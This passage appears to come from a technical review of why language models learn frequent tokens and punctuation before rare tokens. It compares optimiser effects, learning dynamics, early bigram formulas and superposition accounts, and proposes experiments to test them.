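Skewed token frequencies alone do not make SGD worse than Adam. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained 160-million-parameter models on the same amount of text with different batch sizes. Well-tuned SGD with momentum matched Adam when batches were small but fell well behind when they were large. SGD with momentum also did slightly better than Adam in a one-billion-parameter model trained for 850,000 steps on batches of 16 sequences.

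The text was equally skewed in all of these runs, so the skew can't explain the gap by itself. Srećković and colleagues conclude that no earlier explanation directly accounts for their results. But small batches give SGD more steps for the same amount of text, and SGD also caught up when the researchers trained it longer at a fixed batch size. We would expect this if SGD learns rare tokens slowly rather than not at all.

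The small updates that SGD gives to rare tokens can't fully explain the order of learning, because the same order appears in models trained with Adam. Pythia, for example, was trained with Adam, and its predictions first approached token frequencies and then used longer and longer contexts.

Adam rescales each weight separately, which helps most with weights used for only one token, such as the entries of a readout row. All tokens share the attention and MLP weights, so the gradients of these weights mix contributions from the whole batch, and Adam can't enlarge the rare token's part. The gradient on a rare token's own row is also noisier, because a two-million-token batch contains only 20 occurrences of the rare token in the example, and this noise makes successive updates partly cancel.

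Adam can also leave rare tokens with too little probability. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, attributes this to the way Adam divides each update by the size of recent gradients. A rare token's logit gets one large upward gradient when the token appears, followed by many small downward ones. The large gradient immediately raises the divisor, which shrinks the upward update. The divisor then falls, which makes the later downward updates relatively large.

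Kar solved the case of a token that appears at regular intervals under RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without momentum. Let q be the token's true frequency, B the number of tokens in a batch, and β₂ the setting that controls how slowly the divisor changes. The size of the bias depends on

κ = (1 − β₂)/(qB)

When the divisor changes slowly, the model's probability for a rare token settles at κ/(2(e^(κ/2) − 1)) times the token's true frequency. With β₂ = 0.95 and batches of 4,096 tokens, the probability for a token with a frequency of 0.000012 settles at about 77% of its true frequency, and for a token ten times rarer, at about 3%. The bias for rare tokens was even larger when tokens arrived at random intervals.

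Large batches mostly remove this bias. With Pythia's batches of two million tokens, κ reaches 1 only for a token that occurs about once in 40 million, so the bias explains little of the order in which Pythia learns tokens.

The optimiser Muon gives each update matrix roughly equal strength in all the directions it contains, so a few strong patterns don't dominate. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports that Muon learned both frequent and rare tokens in short children's stories faster than SGD or Adam. In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (2026), a small GPT-2 trained with Muon for 2,000 steps did better on rare tokens than a fully trained reference model, but worse on frequent ones. The size of the lead that frequent tokens have therefore depends partly on the training method.

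### Strong patterns first

A token may also be learned early because it belongs to a strong pattern in the text. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) start from a table with one row for each token and one column for each context. An entry is 1 if the token ever follows that context in the training text and 0 otherwise. They subtract each column's mean and use singular value decomposition to break the table into components that each link a pattern of tokens to a pattern of contexts. A component's singular value measures its strength.

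In their small example about plants and animals, the strongest component separates plants from animals. The next one separates mammals from other animals.

To predict the order of learning, Zhao and Thrampoulidis use a result that Saxe and colleagues derived in 2013 for two-layer linear networks. Let s be a component's singular value and a the strength with which the network has learned it so far. In suitable units of time, a grows as

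da/dt = 2a(s − a)

Growth is slow at first, speeds up, and levels off at s. If two components start at a = 1, one with s = 1,000 reaches half its final value in about one-seventh of the time taken by one with s = 100.

This can favour groups over single tokens. If we ignore centring and overlap with other patterns, a group of m tokens that can all follow the same n contexts has a singular value of √(mn). A comma that follows 10,000 contexts has a singular value of 100. A thousand nouns that share the same 1,000 contexts have a singular value of 1,000, even though each noun appears in fewer contexts than the comma. The network should then learn "a noun belongs here" before it learns the comma's pattern. This fits Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2 separated groups of verbs no later than individual verbs.

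The calculation assumes squared error and gives each context a vector that training can move freely. A real network computes that vector from the words in the context, so similar contexts get similar vectors. This difference matters because most long contexts occur only once. If every context occurred only once, each column would have a single 1, no two tokens would share a context, and each token's singular value would be roughly the square root of its number of occurrences. A token with a frequency of 0.05 would then have a singular value about 70 times that of a token with a frequency of 0.00001, and this account would be another version of the frequency explanation.

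The optimiser Muon can be used to test the account because it evens out the strength of different components in each update. In a toy task with broad and narrow categories, *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* found that a model trained with Muon learned both at a more even pace. The advantage of strong patterns therefore seems to depend on the optimiser as well as the text.

### A formula for the first steps of training

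Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived approximate formulas for the weights of an attention-only transformer early in training. They build the weights from three tables of text statistics:

- The *bigram map* B records how often one token directly follows another.
- The *interchangeability map* BᵀB gives a high score to two tokens that tend to follow the same tokens.
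- The *context map* Φ records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text.

If the weights start at or near zero, the readout after s steps of size η is approximately sηB. The matrices that determine what attention copies forward follow a combination of B and Φ and grow roughly with s². The matrices that determine which positions attention copies from combine all three maps and grow roughly with s⁴. If all weights start at exactly zero, the readout first changes at step one, the matrices for what is copied at step two, and the matrices for where it is copied from at step three. This order gives a mechanism for the model's move from short sequences to longer contexts.

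Token frequency enters through the bigram map. For current token i and next token j, its entry is

Bᵢⱼ = P(i)P(j | i) − P(i)/V

where V is the vocabulary size. Summed over all current tokens, these entries come to the frequency of j minus 1/V. That sum is positive for the common token in the earlier example and negative for the rare one, the same result as counting pulls and pushes.

The formula also predicts differences between equally frequent tokens. Averaged over the places where j occurs, its logit initially rises roughly in proportion to

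P(j) Σᵢ P(i | j)²

where P(i | j) is the chance that token i came just before j. The sum is 1 if j always follows the same token and 0.01 if it follows 100 tokens equally often. A name that nearly always follows the same first name should therefore start faster than an equally common semicolon, which can follow thousands of words. A closing quotation mark should start faster than the semicolon because it often follows a full stop or a comma. Punctuation thus gets no general advantage at this stage.

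Later measurements suggest any such effect is small or short-lived. In Chang and colleagues' regression, which included token frequency, adding a token's probability given the previous four tokens barely improved the prediction of when the model learned it.

The proof assumes full-batch gradient descent with a learning rate of at least 1/T, where T is the sequence length, so for sequences of 1,024 tokens it covers at most 20 steps. Im and colleagues report that trained weights stayed close to the formulas beyond that period and that the predicted features were related to the behaviour of a practical language model. But a close match to bigram statistics doesn't show what the later layers add.

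### What comes after a function token

Zhang and colleagues add an explanation for the stage that follows. They propose that predicting a content token from a function token (in "the dog", for example, predicting "dog" from "the") makes a model learn new features. They trained two models with the same design on 627 billion tokens, one with two layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the other with 32 layers and 8 billion. They then divided the loss according to the current and next token:

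| Current token → next token | Loss, 1.5B | Loss, 8B | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| content → function | 1.90 | 1.64 | 0.26 (14%) |
| function → function | 2.12 | 1.87 | 0.25 (12%) |
| content → content | 3.69 | 3.08 | 0.61 (17%) |
| function → content | 4.88 | 4.27 | 0.61 (13%) |

Both models learned to predict function tokens sooner than content tokens. In the smaller model, the losses for "the", "of" and the comma fell quickly in the first 3,000 steps, about 2% of training. Predicting a content token after a function token was the hardest task throughout.

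A task can have a high loss without contributing most to learning. Many nouns can follow "the", so much of the loss after "the" would remain however many features the model learned. The larger model also improved on content tokens by the same amount after function tokens as after content tokens, and by a larger percentage after content tokens.

The group's share of the total loss also depends on how often it occurs. Function tokens make up 40% of the text by definition. With the smaller model's losses, predicting content tokens after function tokens adds more to the total loss than predicting them after content tokens only if at least 65% of function tokens come before a content token. That's plausible, but a larger share of the loss wouldn't show that these predictions create the features.

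For more direct evidence, Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on the smaller model at steps 3,000, 50,000 and 130,000. The number of features grew, and function tokens activated most of them at every checkpoint. But as in the finished model, counting the features a token activates is biased towards frequent tokens, and it doesn't show which predictions led the model to learn a feature.

Researchers could test the claim by training two models. For the first, they would leave out of the loss all predictions of content tokens that follow function tokens. For the second, they would leave out an equal number of other content-token predictions. If the first model developed far fewer features than the second at the same performance on the remaining text, the result would support the claim.

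Even then, the proposal would mainly explain what the model learns after it can predict common tokens, not why it learns those tokens first. Because Zhang and colleagues define function tokens by frequency, the proposal also can't separate frequency from grammatical role.

### Could shared directions determine the order?

Frequent tokens may be learned first and represented in directions with little interference, so that later tokens must share the remaining directions. The order of learning would then determine the overlap. Superposition would explain the order itself only if a shortage of dimensions also delayed the learning of later tokens.

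Such a delay is possible because a new feature that overlaps with established ones causes interference, so making it stronger may worsen other predictions. The model may have to rearrange several directions before it can represent the feature well. By the earlier argument comparing p with p², frequent features that are often active together would need more room than rare ones.

But a toy network learns frequent features first even when nothing overlaps. In the linear toy loss of Elhage and colleagues, replace a feature's importance with its frequency p, and give it a dimension of its own. If its direction has length a, its loss is p(1 − a²)², and gradient descent lengthens it at the rate

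da/dt = 4pa(1 − a²)

A feature that is half as frequent takes twice as long to grow from the same starting length to any given length. Its direction is at right angles to all the others, so interference can't explain the delay.

Three theories of language-model training also predict that models learn some patterns before others, even without a shortage of dimensions for tokens. Im and colleagues give the hidden state one dimension for every token in the vocabulary. The geometric result that Zhao and Thrampoulidis build on assumes at least that many dimensions. Kunstner and Bach use a complete table of token pairs.

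Most toy-model studies of superposition measure how features are arranged at the end of training. Shi and colleagues stress that the well-known diagrams of which features a network drops, shares or keeps apart show trained solutions. These diagrams reveal little about which feature was learned first. The survey also cites an exact calculation by Tom McGrath for two features in one dimension without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the network can align them in the same direction and confuse them, so a frequent feature doesn't always get a direction to itself.

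A 2026 theory by Chen and others (separate from the AEGIS fine-tuning work) comes closer to linking superposition with training time. According to Shi and colleagues, it derives power-law learning from a superposition bottleneck in a particular model. That could explain how quickly the overall loss falls, but it wouldn't by itself show that the bottleneck causes the comma to be learned earlier than a rare noun.

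The checkpoint evidence doesn't fit a simple first-come, first-served account either. Most of the features that Ge and colleagues followed in Pythia changed direction sharply around step 1,000, so the early ones did not simply keep their original directions. Early features could still have gained a lasting advantage by ending up with less overlap.

None of the checkpoint studies described so far changed only the number of dimensions, so we can't tell from them how much a shortage of dimensions affects the order in which tokens are learned. Michaelov and colleagues found the same order in models of very different sizes. This is weak evidence that width doesn't matter much, because those models also differ in depth, and even the widest have far more tokens than dimensions.

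Researchers could test whether a shortage of dimensions delays the learning of rare tokens by training models with a vocabulary of 1,000 tokens at widths from 50 to 1,000, keeping the depth and the training text fixed. If it does, the delay should shrink as the width grows. At the largest width, each token could have its own direction, though the model would still have other features to represent. The learning rate would need separate tuning at each width, and the comparison should account for wider models learning faster overall.

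### Punctuation and nouns at equal frequency

Chang and colleagues' regression suggests that GPT-2 learns punctuation somewhat earlier than nouns, even after controlling for frequency. This is useful evidence, but the result depends on how the regression models the effect of frequency, and very common punctuation marks have no equally common nouns to compare them with.

The explanations make different predictions for a punctuation mark and an equally frequent noun:

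| Explanation | Which should come first at equal frequency? |
|---|---|
| Number of gradient updates | neither, unless one has more similar contexts |
| Strong statistical patterns | the token whose contexts form the stronger shared pattern |
| Early bigram learning | the token that follows fewer different tokens |
| Function-token proposal | neither, if frequency alone defines a function token |
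| Shortage of dimensions | neither, unless one needs more room |

If models learned punctuation earlier than other tokens of equal frequency, that would be evidence that something besides the number of updates matters, but it wouldn't favour superposition as the explanation. Each position holds only one token, whether that token is a noun or a semicolon, so there is no obvious reason for a semicolon's direction to have less interference than a noun's.

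Researchers could directly compare rarer punctuation, such as semicolons and brackets, with nouns that occur equally often in the actual training text. They could measure learning progress for each token against a baseline, the surprisal that frequency alone gives. They should also match the tokens on how variable the preceding tokens are and how well the finished model predicts them. The readout's learning speed should be the same across runs, because He and colleagues showed that changing it can change when tokens are learned.

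Testing the comma itself requires changing the text. Researchers could replace each comma with a token picked at random from 100 new ones that all mean "comma". If commas make up 5% of the text, each new token would make up about 0.05% and keep the comma's grammatical role. Researchers could then compare these tokens with ordinary nouns that are equally frequent. As a control, they could split a very common content word into new tokens of that same frequency.

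If the number of updates to each token's row determines the order, the model should learn the new commas about as late as the nouns. If the order depends mainly on learning to recognise where a comma belongs, it should learn them earlier, because all 100 tokens would train the same features in the hidden state. The control would show whether this advantage is specific to punctuation or appears when any common token is split. Even a perfect model couldn't predict which of the 100 commas comes next, which adds log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, to the surprisal of each one. Adding up the probabilities of all 100 would remove that penalty and show when the model had learned where commas go.
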